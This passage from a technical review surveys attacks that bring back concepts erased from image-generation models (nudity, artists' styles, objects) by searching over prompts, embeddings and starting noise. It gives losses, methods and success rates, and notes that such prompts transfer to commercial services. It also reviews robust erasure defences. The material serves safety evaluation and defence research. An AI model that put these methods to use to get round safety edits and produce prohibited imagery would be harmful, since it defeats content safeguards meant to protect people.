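Some of these recoveries exceed the unedited model's own performance. Raters scored pictures made with the learned words higher than the unedited model's pictures. After UCE had erased garbage trucks, a learned word brought them back in 89.6% of pictures, compared with 83.2% for the unedited model. A nudity detector counted 171 exposed body parts across the test set, compared with about 100 for the unedited model. A learned word is fitted to example pictures of exactly what the attacker wants, so it can evidently evoke that thing more strongly than its ordinary name does. A recovery rate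 is therefore a poor measure of how much of the original ability survived the edit.

Pham and colleagues think the edits work like input filters, which change the inputs that produce a concept but leave the concept in the model. As evidence, they took a word embedding learned on a model edited to erase Van Gogh's style and used it in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it also produced his style.

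They also write that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which their results contradict. With Forget-Me-Not, the learned word recovered no churches or English springers (a breed of dog), and it recovered chain saws in only 0.2% of pictures. With Selective Amnesia, it recovered chain saws in 2.0% of pictures and springers in 8.2%. But it recovered parachutes in at least 77% of pictures with every method.

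When a search fails to recover a concept, as with churches in Forget-Me-Not, there are at least three possible explanations: the edit removed the concept, it damaged the model so badly that the model can no longer draw it, or the search missed an input that would have worked. A later experiment in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used a Forget-Me-Not model that still drew churches for 52% of ordinary prompts, and for 96% after a search over real words. Pham and colleagues' model drew none even when asked for them by name. So the two groups tested very different edits under the same name, and the search failed on the heavier one. This fits the damage explanation but doesn't prove it. The edit may also have removed churches, since Pham and colleagues found in a control that textual inversion works much worse on concepts a model has hardly seen in training.

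### Searching over real words

An optimizer can adjust a word embedding slightly in any direction, but to find a prompt it has to choose among discrete words, with no small steps between them. The text encoder's vocabulary has about 49,000 entries, so there are about 120 trillion possible sequences of just three. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions two ways to search for prompts. One is a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate prompts and keeps the better ones. The other is to adjust embeddings freely and then replace each with the nearest real word.

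Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, took the second route. The original model first draws a picture of, say, a French horn from an ordinary prompt p. The program adds noise to that picture and gives it to both the original and the erased model. It then looks for a new prompt p′ that makes the erased model predict what the original predicts for p:

loss(p′) = ‖ε_original(z, t, p) − ε_erased(z, t, p′)‖²

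The program computes the loss using real words but applies each correction to continuous embeddings. When an embedding moves closer to a different word, that word replaces the old one in the prompt. The method requires the weights of both the edited and original models, which is little obstacle for edits of Stable Diffusion because the original weights are public.

Chin and colleagues kept only test prompts for which the original model produced the concept and the protected model didn't. They generated three images for each optimized prompt and counted a success if any showed the concept. On ESD models, prompts built from scratch brought back French horns in 63% of cases and cars in 40%. Inserting new words into the original prompt succeeded less often, in 30% of cases for French horns and 35% for cars.

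Those numbers look less impressive next to the baselines. Inserting random words, with no optimization, brought back French horns in 19% of cases and cars in 23%. Shuffling the words of the original prompt brought back cars in 22%. For cars, random insertions therefore worked about two-thirds as often as optimized ones.

Chin and colleagues also found that safety steering can make a search miss weaknesses that the model still has. Their attack on the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion produced nudity for 26% of prompts when the steering was on during both the search and the test. When they switched it off for the search and back on for the test, the rate rose to 41%.

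UnlearnDiffAtk, the method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need the original model. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can double as a classifier: given a noisy picture and several captions, the caption that gives the smallest prediction error is the model's best label. If E(c) is the average squared error on picture x with caption c, and all captions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

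p(c′ | x) = 1 / Σ_j exp[E(c′) − E(c_j)]

The attacker supplies a picture x of the erased concept and looks for the prompt c′ that the erased model is most likely to assign to it, which means making the sum small. Each term satisfies exp(a − b) ≤ ½ exp(2a) + ½ exp(−2b), and the part with b doesn't depend on c′, so Zhang and colleagues minimize E(c′). This is the same loss that Concept Inversion uses, but they search only over real words and put a few of them in front of the original prompt.

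This attack requires the erased model's weights and one suitable picture. Pictures from the internet worked, and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as those from version 1.4, the base for the erased models. On ESD models, church detections rose from 14% to 60%, parachutes from 4% to 54% and tench (a fish) from 2% to 36%. The style classifier ranked Van Gogh first in 32% of cases, up from 2%, and in the top three in 76%, up from 16%. Prompting4Debugging came close on the same models, with 56% for churches and 30% for Van Gogh.

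On one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card, UnlearnDiffAtk took 26 to 39 minutes per prompt and Prompting4Debugging took 35 to 51. Both were much slower than most of the preference searches described earlier.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a random control, using a model with nudity erased by ESD. Ordinary prompts produced nudity in 20% of cases. Putting random words in front of them, with as many tries as the optimizer had steps, raised this to 58%, and optimized words raised it to 76%. Random guessing accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, and someone without the weights or any knowledge of machine learning could do it. This is a more serious weakness than the 76%, because it means the erasure depends on the exact wording of the prompt.

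### Starting from nothing

In those tests of UnlearnDiffAtk, the original prompt stays in place, so a prompt that recovers Van Gogh's style still names Van Gogh. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a prompt built from random tokens, which are words or pieces of words, can also recover an erased concept. Its method, RECORD, uses the loss from Prompting4Debugging and so needs both the original and the erased weights. RECORD changes one position in the prompt at a time. It uses a sample of random tokens to estimate which direction in embedding space would lower the loss, then ranks the entire vocabulary by how far each token's embedding points that way. It computes the loss exactly for the best candidates and accepts a replacement only if the loss also falls on a fixed reference set. Because the loss can only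 go down, the search eventually reaches a prompt that it can't improve by changing any single token.

Beerens and colleagues made 50 prompts for each erased model and generated ten pictures from each prompt. On ESD models, churches appeared in 75% of the pictures, up from 20% with the plain request, and parachutes in 45%, up from 0.8%. On SalUn models, the rate for churches rose from 4% to 71%. Older attacks did much worse for churches on ESD. Prompting4Debugging reached 25%, and UnlearnDiffAtk reached 5%, well below the 20% with no attack.

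Differences in test setup explain much of UnlearnDiffAtk's fall from 60% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues kept the original prompt and its original starting noise. Beerens and colleagues had the attack fill a much longer prompt that began almost entirely random, and they averaged over many images.

ScissorHands, which resets the weights most closely tied to a concept and then retrains the model, was the one edit that resisted RECORD. Against it, RECORD produced churches in 9% of pictures, parachutes in 2% and garbage trucks in 1%. Beerens and colleagues attribute this to damage to the model, citing earlier work in which ScissorHands reduced image quality far more than other methods did. RECORD also needs a lot of memory, which limited them to one training picture at a time on an H100.

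### Attacking without the model

*Ring-A-Bell* needs the least access of any of these attacks. It runs offline with only the text encoder, so the attacker doesn't need the original or the erased image network. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) collects pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the concept, and averages the differences in the text encoder's output to get a direction for the concept. The attacker adds some of that direction to the embedding of a target prompt, then uses a genetic algorithm to find real words whose embedding is close to the result.

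The lack of feedback weakens the results, at least for objects and styles. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reprints a comparison on ESD models in which Ring-A-Bell did worse than the unaltered prompts, producing churches for 2% of prompts instead of 14% and Van Gogh's style for none instead of 2%. For nudity, it raised the rate from 21% to 49%. A plausible reason is that many different words and scenes suggest nudity, whereas a church classifier counts only images of a church.

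### Training a language model to write the prompts

The method that Kolton and colleagues propose, also called ReLAPSe, hands the search to a language model with seven billion parameters. Training changes the language model's weights while the image generator stays frozen, so this still counts as a search over inputs. The language model reads an ordinary prompt and writes several replacements. The program takes a picture of the erased concept, adds noise, and gives each replacement y a reward equal to how much it helps the erased generator predict that noise, compared with an empty prompt:

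reward(y) = ‖ε − ε(z, t, ∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε(z, t, y)‖²

averaged over several noise levels. Training then makes prompts that scored above their group's average more likely. The attacker has to be able to read the erased generator's noise predictions, which a public website doesn't reveal, but doesn't need the original model.

In one version, the language model trains on a single target picture until it succeeds. In the other, shared version, it trains on a whole collection and then writes a new prompt for each request without further search. On ESD, the single-picture version recovered churches in 96% of cases and parachutes in 98%, compared with 84% and 94% for the shared version. The gap was much wider on some stronger edits, such as SalUn, where nudity returned for 58% of prompts with the single-picture version and 7% with the shared one. Kolton and colleagues ran everything on one A100 and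 name the long initial training as the main limitation of the shared version.

Two features of the experiment make these rates look better than they are. The language model samples several prompts for each test case, and the case counts as a success if any of them works, whereas the rates for competing attacks come from earlier papers with their own rules. The one example that Kolton and colleagues print for parachutes also still contains the word "parachute" and reads like a more colourful version of the original request. If rewording is enough to get a parachute from an ESD model, the edit is even more fragile than the elaborate attacks suggest, but the language model has only found a more effective way to word the request.

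### Other starting noises and other models

An optimized prompt could work with only one starting noise. Chin and colleagues tried each of their successful nudity prompts on ten new starting noises. On average, a prompt worked with a little over seven of the ten on ESD and more than nine on Safe Latent Diffusion. RECORD's rates already average over ten pictures per prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk and ReLAPSe keep the starting noise that comes with each test prompt, so their rates are weaker evidence that a prompt works with other noises.

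Prompts transfer unevenly between models. Those that Chin and colleagues built from scratch to get nudity from ESD also worked on Safe Latent Diffusion at least 95% of the time and on a model with a negative prompt 62% of the time. Prompts found on those systems worked on ESD only 18% to 41% of the time. The prompts found on ESD also worked on the unedited model 81% of the time, which suggests that most of them are strong requests for nudity in odd wording and don't exploit a quirk of ESD.

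Chin and colleagues then tried the prompts that had bypassed the safeguards on all four of their protected models on commercial services. Midjourney produced nudity for 31% of these prompts and DALL·E 3 for 9%. The researchers had developed the prompts without access to either model, so attackers can use open-weight models to prepare attacks on closed ones. DALL·E 3's much lower rate suggests that a company can do a lot to stop such attacks.

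Zhang and colleagues report that words found on ESD also worked 82% of the time on a Forget-Me-Not model with nudity erased. This is weak evidence of transfer, because ordinary prompts already produced nudity from a Forget-Me-Not model 88% of the time in Kolton and colleagues' comparison. On Forget-Me-Not versions of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the rates were 39% and 49%. Kolton and colleagues call ReLAPSe's strategies transferable, but their results tables give one rate for each attacked model and none for prompts carried from one model to another.

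### Embeddings compared with readable prompts

Garbage trucks on ESD models show how far the reported rates spread. The Prompting4Debugging figure comes from the tests of Zhang and colleagues.

| Search | What it varies | Before (%) | After (%) | Counted over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting4Debugging | added words | 2 | 20 | 50 prompts |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | added words | 2 | 24 | 50 prompts |
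| RECORD | whole prompt | 6.2 | 38.8 | 500 pictures |
| ReLAPSe, shared | whole prompt | 2 | 50 | 50 prompts, any of several rewrites |
| ReLAPSe, single picture | whole prompt | 2 | 82 | 50 prompts, any of several rewrites |
| Concept Inversion | one word embedding | 0.8 | 57.0 | 500 pictures |
| Beerens and colleagues | full text embedding | 6.2 | 98.8 | 500 pictures |

The rows come from different models, classifiers and counting rules, so the ranking is unreliable. Only the two experiments by Beerens and colleagues allow a clean comparison of prompts and embeddings, because they used the same erased models and classifier for both attacks. The rate for garbage trucks rose from 39% with prompts to 99% with embeddings. For Van Gogh's style on ESD, the rates were 3.4% with no attack, 64.0% with prompts and 99.8% with embeddings. On Ablating Concepts, they were 32%, 94% and over 99%. On ScissorHands,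 the rate for nudity rose from 21% with prompts to at least 83% with embeddings, but the rate for garbage trucks stayed at 18% or less even with embeddings.

Embeddings are easier to find than prompts because the search can follow the gradient of the loss without being restricted to real words. Every prompt has an embedding, so a search over embeddings includes every solution available to a search over words, and many more. Beerens and colleagues started from many random points in the embedding space and found an embedding that recovers Van Gogh's style near every region they sampled. The same was true of the unedited model, so the result reflects the embedding space as much as the edit. *R.A.C.E* (2024) reports that a shift in the text embedding optimized for a single denoising step is enough to bring back an erased concept.

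In contrast, Chin and colleagues' attack on ESD succeeded less often when they skipped the conversion to real words and optimized the embeddings directly. Its success rate fell from 63% to 25% for French horns and from 51% to 13% for nudity. The better solutions were still available, so the search must have either missed them or found embeddings that fitted the training picture and little else. Overfitting seems the likelier explanation, because Chin and colleagues fitted each embedding to one picture, while Beerens and colleagues used many. Restricting the search to real words may have reduced overfitting. Either way, a given search can fail to find effective embeddings even though they are easier to find in principle.

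An attacker needs the model's weights both to find an embedding and to use it. The search runs the network backwards to calculate how the loss changes with each number in the embedding, and the finished embedding has to enter the model at a point that a website's text box doesn't reach. Once someone has found a readable prompt, it can be typed into a text box without access to the weights. Learning the embedding on the original model mostly failed when Chin and colleagues tried it. They learned embeddings for nudity on the unedited Stable Diffusion, and 12% worked on ESD. Pham and colleagues saw a Van Gogh embedding transfer, but from the erased model to the original. The edit does block the usual inputs that produce the concept, and the search needs the edited weights to find others that still work.

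Training against such searches might also block the prompts and embeddings they find, but results so far are mixed. *SuMa* (2025) reports that the edit proposed in *R.A.C.E* still fails against Concept Inversion, and that another edit, STEREO, resists it with some loss of image quality.

### Optimized prompts against safety-tuned models

The attack experiments by Pham, Chin, Zhang, Beerens, Kolton and their colleagues all used models with particular concepts erased or suppressed. None used a model tuned on preferences between safe and unsafe pictures, and there is much less evidence about such models.

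Liu and colleagues tested AlignGuard, their preference-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts from four automated attacks, including Prompting4Debugging and Ring-A-Bell. Depending on the attack, 7% to 12% of AlignGuard's pictures were unsafe, compared with 43% to 67% for the untuned model and 21% to 43% for ESD-u. AlignGuard's rate on the same kind of prompts without an attack was 7%, so the attacks added at most five percentage points.

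The attacks may not have been very strong, however. Prompting4Debugging raised the figure for ESD-u only from 22% to 23%, although Chin and colleagues had used it to defeat about half of the nudity prompts that ESD handled safely. Some of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues counted seven categories of harm and retrained ESD-u for them. The choice of model for the search may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they optimized the prompts against AlignGuard and ESD-u or against the original Stable Diffusion. If they used the original, they tested whether prompts transfer to AlignGuard, but not whether a direct search would beat it. Someone who has downloaded the tuned weights would search on them directly and could also learn embeddings, which Liu and colleagues didn't try.

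## Erasure trained to resist adversarial inputs

A developer can run the same searches before release that an attacker would run afterwards. In robust erasure, the developer erases the concept's name, searches for an input that brings the concept back, erases that input too, and repeats the process. *Receler* (2023) was an early example. Later methods search over different kinds of input, and the kind of input affects which attacks they resist.

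### AdvUnlearn

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers train a classifier on inputs altered to fool it. Applied directly to erasure, it would solve

min over θ of [ max over c′ of loss(θ, c′) ]

where θ is the model's weights, c′ is an input close to the concept's name, and the loss measures how badly the erasure fails on that input. The inner step finds the worst input for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights to deal with it.

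AdvUnlearn comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, a team that includes developers of UnlearnDiffAtk. It loosens the min-max problem by giving each side its own loss to minimize:

attacker's loss = ‖ε_θ(x, c′) − ε_original(x, c)‖²

defender's loss = ESD loss for c\* + γ · ‖ε_θ(x, r) − ε_original(x, r)‖²

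The attacker uses the loss from Prompting4Debugging, with the concept's name as c. The search adjusts the embedding of an extra word in front of the prompt, and c\* is the best input it finds. The defender then applies ESD's training to c\*. The second term in the defender's loss, weighted by γ, keeps the model's predictions close to the original's for ordinary prompts r, drawn from a list of 243.

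Zhang and colleagues tried several versions on nudity and attacked each with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Version | Part trained | Attack success (%) | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | none | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | image network | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | image network | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | image network | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
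| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Adversarial training alone made the image network harder to attack but reduced the quality of its images. Adding the ordinary prompts restored most of the quality but removed most of the resistance. Only training the text encoder instead produced both a low attack success rate and decent images. Plain ESD on the text encoder has an even lower attack success rate, but its FID suggests that it broke the generator.

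The search makes training slow. The 1,000 rounds took 79 seconds each on an RTX A6000, or about 22 hours in all. A cruder one-step search cut this to under three and a half hours, but the attack success rate rose to 28.9%.

The finished encoder also lowered the attack success rate when used in other models, from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 90.1% to 61.3% in DreamShaper, a community model. But anyone with the weights can put the original encoder back just as easily.

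### RECE

RECE, from Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, replaces the slow search with a formula. It starts with a UCE edit, which changes the cross-attention matrices from W_old to W_new. It then looks for an embedding c′ that gives the new matrices nearly the same output as the concept's embedding c gave the old ones:

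minimize Σ ‖W_new·c′ − W_old·c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

The sum runs over the key and value matrices. As with UCE, there is an exact solution:

c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀW_new)⁻¹ · (Σ W_newᵀW_old) · c

In the one-number example of UCE, the edit reduced the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 and the erased concept had embedding 1. With λ = 0, the formula gives c′ = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, which the edited model turns back into 1. A real model has many matrices, and one embedding has to work for all of them, so the match is usually approximate. RECE erases c′ with another UCE edit, calculates a new c′ for the new matrices, and repeats the process. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for styles, and the procedure takes about three seconds.

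The λ term keeps c′ small, because erasing c′ without it badly damaged unrelated pictures. A smaller c′ changes the matrices less, but it also means the model is trained against a weaker attack. With λ = 0.1 in the example, c′ is 1.08 and the output is only 0.86.

On 4,703 ordinary test prompts, NudeNet detected 66 exposed body parts in RECE's pictures, 186 in UCE's and 646 in the unedited model's. Those prompts don't test the worst case. RECE's formula finds only embeddings that reproduce the old keys and values, but an attacker can use any embedding that produces a nude picture.

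### STEREO

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) erases a concept in two stages. The first, "search thoroughly enough", alternates between erasing the concept and finding new inputs that restore it, using textual inversion, the technique behind Concept Inversion. The second, "robustly erase once", removes the concept in a single round of training, with an anchor concept to limit the damage. When *VisualErase* timed STEREO on Van Gogh's style, the run took half an hour on an H100, and 6,000 of its 6,600 training updates were for textual inversion.

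*SuMa* tries to cover more than the individual inputs a search finds. It builds a subspace, meaning a set of directions, that represents the concept and maps it onto the subspace of a similar concept, so that a request for a garbage truck, for example, produces a semi-trailer truck. *SuMa* reports attack success rates comparable to STEREO's.

### Results of text-side attacks

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier attacks on a range of erased models. The table gives success rates for nudity, as judged by NudeNet. MMA and Ring-A-Bell produce their prompts without access to the erased model.

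| Attack (%) | ESD | UCE | RECE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | SalUn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMA | 13.1 | 32.6 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.5 | 29.5 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Prompting4Debugging | 69.0 | 76.1 | 66.2 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 15.5 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.1 | 78.9 | 63.4 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 13.4 |
| Concept Inversion | 74.7 | 49.3 | 66.9 | 76.8 | 16.9 | 2.8 |

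AdvUnlearn and STEREO are much better at resisting attacks that search for real words. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds about a third as often against them as against ESD. RECE helps much less, and Concept Inversion works better against RECE than against plain UCE.

The last row shows that resistance to one kind of search may not extend to another. Concept Inversion, which learns a word embedding, works as well against AdvUnlearn as against ESD. For Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn held UnlearnDiffAtk to 2%, but Concept Inversion reached 44%, compared with 8% against ESD. A likely reason is that AdvUnlearn leaves the image network intact, so Concept Inversion only has to get past the encoder. STEREO held Concept Inversion to 4% on the same style, probably because it trains on words found in a similar way.

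Resistance also doesn't always carry over from one concept to another. SalUn, which uses no adversarial training, has the lowest Concept Inversion rate in the table, but the rate against it for tench was 58%. The loss of picture quality mentioned earlier may partly explain its low rates for nudity.

Reported attack success rates can differ more between two papers testing the same defence than between two defences in one paper. Zhang and colleagues found that Concept Inversion beat AdvUnlearn on nudity in 39.4% of cases, about half the rate that Xiang and colleagues report. They did find the same pattern on objects: for garbage trucks, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 8% of cases and Concept Inversion in 44%. For UnlearnDiffAtk against RECE on nudity, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* reports 21.8%, while Xiang and colleagues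 report 63.4%. The lower figure comes from a model erased with a long list of related terms, and its pictures are much worse.

### Three methods from 2026

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversarial search but changes the training target. Li and colleagues argue that a single word represents a concept poorly. After ESD had erased nudity, the model's predictions for some related words had hardly changed. AEGIS therefore replaces the concept's name in ESD's target with a learned embedding. It adjusts this embedding until the original model's prediction for it is close to both the original and the edited model's predictions for the name. Li and colleagues expect the learned embedding to lie nearer the centre of the concept.

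AEGIS also protects other concepts without using example prompts, by penalizing distance from the original weights. When an erasing step would push the weights further away, AEGIS removes part of that movement, and removes more as training goes on.

Against AEGIS, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 8.5% of cases, Van Gogh's style in 12% and churches in 6%. Prompting4Debugging recovered them more often, in 12%, 36% and 28% of cases. Li and colleagues report that UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 64.8% of cases against AdvUnlearn, but to match the other methods, they tested the version that trains the image network. This understates the robustness of the version its developers recommend, which trains the text encoder, but it is arguably the right comparison for open weights, where a user can swap the encoder. The main tests of AEGIS use only attacks that produce real words, so they give little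 evidence about its resistance to learned embeddings, which Concept Inversion used successfully against AdvUnlearn.

HiRM, the method from *Localized Concept Erasure*, uses no adversarial inputs. It trains only the first block of the text encoder but sets the target at the last block, where the meaning of the whole phrase comes together. The loss is

(1/T) · Σ ‖h_t − k·r_t‖²

where h_t is the encoder's final output for the t-th of T tokens, r_t is a random direction and k is a fixed scale. In a second version, the target is the output for a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 22.5% of cases with random targets and 19.0% with chosen ones.

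HiRM also reportedly gives strong resistance for objects and styles with little harm to other concepts. It was tested on ten objects and three styles, each erased separately. In one test, the original model starts a picture of the erased concept and the edited model finishes it. In the other, the program adds extra noise during generation. A classifier found the erased concept in 9.4% and 7.0% of the pictures, respectively, while accuracy on unrelated concepts was 81.1%. STEREO had lower recovery rates, 3.2% and 1.1%, but only 52.8% accuracy on unrelated concepts.

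The developers ran the HiRM tests themselves and took the figures for the other methods from a 2025 paper by Kevin Lu and colleagues. Neither test optimizes an input against HiRM, and the developers report no attack with learned embeddings. As with AdvUnlearn, users can undo the erasure by putting the original encoder back. HiRM's developers say they intend it for deployments that a provider or platform controls, where users can't swap the encoder.

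*VisualErase* changes the image network's predictions directly. As described earlier, it trains the network on pairs of matching pictures, one with the concept and one without, using both the caption and the empty prompt. Suppose z_src is the compressed version of the first picture and z_ref that of the second. Training adds noise ε to the first, giving z_t = α·z_src + σ·ε, and sets the target

target = (z_t − α·z_ref) / σ

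If the network predicts this "noise", subtracting it from z_t and rescaling gives z_ref. For example, suppose that for one number in the grid, z_src = 0.6, z_ref = 0.2, α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. Then z_t = 0.78 and the target is 1.03. Subtracting 0.6 × 1.03 from 0.78 and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.2, the value in the picture without the concept. Another loss keeps the network's predictions for the second picture close to the original model's.

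The developers tested *VisualErase* with seven existing attacks. None recovered Van Gogh's style, and Concept Inversion also failed on Taylor Swift's face and on nudity. The other results for nudity depend on the judge. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases (30.5%), slightly more than for AdvUnlearn or STEREO. The developers' own judge, which combines NudeNet with a vision-language model, flagged none. Their examples of NudeNet's mistakes include armour and puppets, so 30.5% is probably too high. But their judge missed 4 of 19 real cases when they calibrated it, so zero may be too low. Their judge also gives STEREO 0%, so neither judge shows that *VisualErase* resists UnlearnDiffAtk better than STEREO does.

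### Adaptive testing

All six defences have been tested against UnlearnDiffAtk, but it is a general-purpose attack. An adaptive attack, designed around how a specific defence works, can be much more effective. For example, plain textual inversion failed against negative prompts, but the version that Pham and colleagues adapted to them usually succeeded.

An adaptive test would look different for each defence:

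- For AdvUnlearn and HiRM, the attacker would skip the edited encoder and give the image network an embedding from the original one. This needs no optimization.
- For STEREO, the attacker would look for inputs unlike the words that its first stage finds, perhaps by searching over the full text embedding instead of one word.
- For RECE and AEGIS, the attacker would search over embeddings through the whole network. Concept Inversion already does this against RECE, with 66.9% success on nudity.
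- For *VisualErase*, the attacker could optimize the embedding in the empty-prompt slot, since training covers only its usual value.

A failed attack would be evidence that the erasure is robust only if the same search worked on the unedited model and if more computing time and new starting points no longer helped. The test would also need a judge that the defence's developers hadn't tuned, and preferably a separate team with an incentive to break the defence.

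Xiang and colleagues have come closest to such a test so far. After noticing that robust erasure methods mostly train on text, they designed an attack that leaves the prompt empty and searches for a starting noise instead. It recovered nudity from STEREO in 81% of cases, while no text-side attack in their table exceeded 26%. They also ran it against RECE and AdvUnlearn. Because the attack targets a weakness common to many defences, one tailored to a single defence might do better.

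AEGIS and HiRM have had no comparable test, since the attacks in their main comparisons are all older than the defences. *VisualErase* withstood a later version of the noise search, which did not recover Van Gogh's style in any of its cases. But the same team had already written that attack and built the defence with it in mind, so the attack was not adapted to the defence.

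## Experiments that search the starting noise and the denoising path

The noise search that recovered nudity from STEREO works by inversion. The attacker takes a picture of the erased concept, calculates a starting noise from which the edited model should generate that picture, and runs the model from there. No prompt has to describe the concept, so an edit to the model's response to text may have little effect. But the attacker must already have the picture, and the result is a copy of it, so it is debatable what a success proves about the weights. Other experiments produce new images by sampling the starting noise at random or intervening during denoising.

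### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion depends on deterministic sampling. DDIM, the usual deterministic scheduler, first uses the noisy grid z_t and the network's noise prediction ε to estimate the finished grid:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε) / √α_t

Here α_t is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the grid contains more picture and less noise. DDIM then mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise, in the proportions for the next, cleaner step:

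z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

No random numbers enter after the start, so each starting noise leads to one picture. Rearranging the two equations gives the reverse step:

z_t = A · z_{t−1} + B · ε(z_t)

where A and B depend only on the α values. The difficulty is that the network needs z_t to predict the noise, and z_t is what the program is trying to find. Plain inversion uses the prediction for z_{t−1} instead, since the two grids should be similar.

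The substitution introduces a small error. This example follows one number in the grid through a deliberately large step, with √α_t = 0.8 and √α_{t−1} = 0.96. If z_t is 1.00 and the predicted noise is 0.50, the denoising step gives 0.98. Going back with the same prediction returns 1.00, but if the network predicts 0.44 for the cleaner grid, going back with that prediction gives 0.978. The next step back starts from that wrong value, and over a few dozen steps the result can drift well away from the noise that would reproduce the picture.

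### Nine erasure methods and six concepts

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted pictures on models edited with nine erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, SalUn, ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn. The erased concepts were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, though not every method covered every concept. Their inversion refines each reverse step before moving to the next and uses the picture's caption as the prompt.

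The copies were measured by PSNR, which is higher when the pixels match more closely, and 25 decibels was treated as high quality. Every edited model averaged above that, from about 27 for Van Gogh to 34 for nudity. Brushstrokes and bricks were harder to reproduce than smooth surfaces.

A strange enough starting noise might force almost any picture out of a model, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also checked whether the noise was typical. In normal use, the program draws each of the 16,384 numbers in the starting noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log-likelihood of a noise z is

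NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½ · Σ z_i²

where k is 16,384. Random noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. If a model had really lost a concept, they reasoned, drawing it should require noise with an unusual score.

Their measure, relative distance, compares two gaps:

relative distance = gap(erased-concept pictures, random noise) / gap(ordinary photographs, random noise)

Each gap is the distance between two distributions of NLL scores. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that erasure had no effect, because the noise needed to produce the erased concept is then at least as typical as the noise needed for ordinary photographs, and higher values are supposed to mean better erasure. The best result was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes (2.43 in the detailed results), whereas the paper's illustration of successful forgetting has a value of 43.

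But 1 is the wrong baseline. The unedited model scored 2.17 on parachutes, so most of ESD's apparent success was there before the edit. The other concepts show how little the edits changed:

| Concept | Relative distance, unedited | ESD | AdvUnlearn | PSNR, unedited | PSNR, ESD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parachute | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.15 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Church | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
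| Garbage truck | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 29.0 | 28.9 |
| Van Gogh | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Nudity | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Tench | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 31.4 | 31.4 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the edited models still contain the erased concepts. The table is consistent with this, but it would look the same if the test could not detect erasure.

They also looked for several noises that lead to the same picture. For each of five pictures per concept, they started from at least ten unrelated photographs. They adjusted each photograph's compressed grid until the decoder turned it into the target picture, then inverted the grid to get a starting noise. The resulting noises pointed in very different directions, so blocking one would not block the rest. Much of that variety may come from the decoder, which erasure does not change and which can turn many different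 grids into nearly the same picture.

The copies were worse in this test, at about 23 decibels for churches and Van Gogh, and ESD differed more from the unedited model. ESD's relative distance was 6.57 for Van Gogh, up from 4.89 before the edit, and 4.47 for churches, up from 2.94. The score of 2.49 is therefore the best only for the simpler test with one noise per picture.

### Leaving the prompt empty

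TINA, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, uses no text prompt. They found that a prompt naming the erased concept hinders the attack because the edited network counteracts it. On an ESD model with tench erased, ordinary inversion with such a prompt succeeded in 30% of cases. Ordinary inversion with an empty prompt kept a picture's layout but blurred its details.

TINA keeps the empty prompt and corrects the drift. At each reverse step, it adjusts z_t to reduce

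loss(z_t) = ‖A · z_{t−1} + B · ε(z_t, ∅) − z_t‖²

The loss is zero when z_t satisfies the exact reverse equation. The model then generates an image from the resulting noise, again with an empty prompt. This makes the two predictions in the guidance formula identical, so guidance has no effect and can't amplify small errors. On the tench model, the success rate was 46% when the correction was too brief and 70% with the full correction.

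The table compares TINA with the best of the text-side attacks (including Concept Inversion) in the same tests. A dash means Xiang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

| Erasure method | Nudity: text (%) | Nudity: TINA (%) | Van Gogh: text (%) | Van Gogh: TINA (%) | Tench: text (%) | Tench: TINA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
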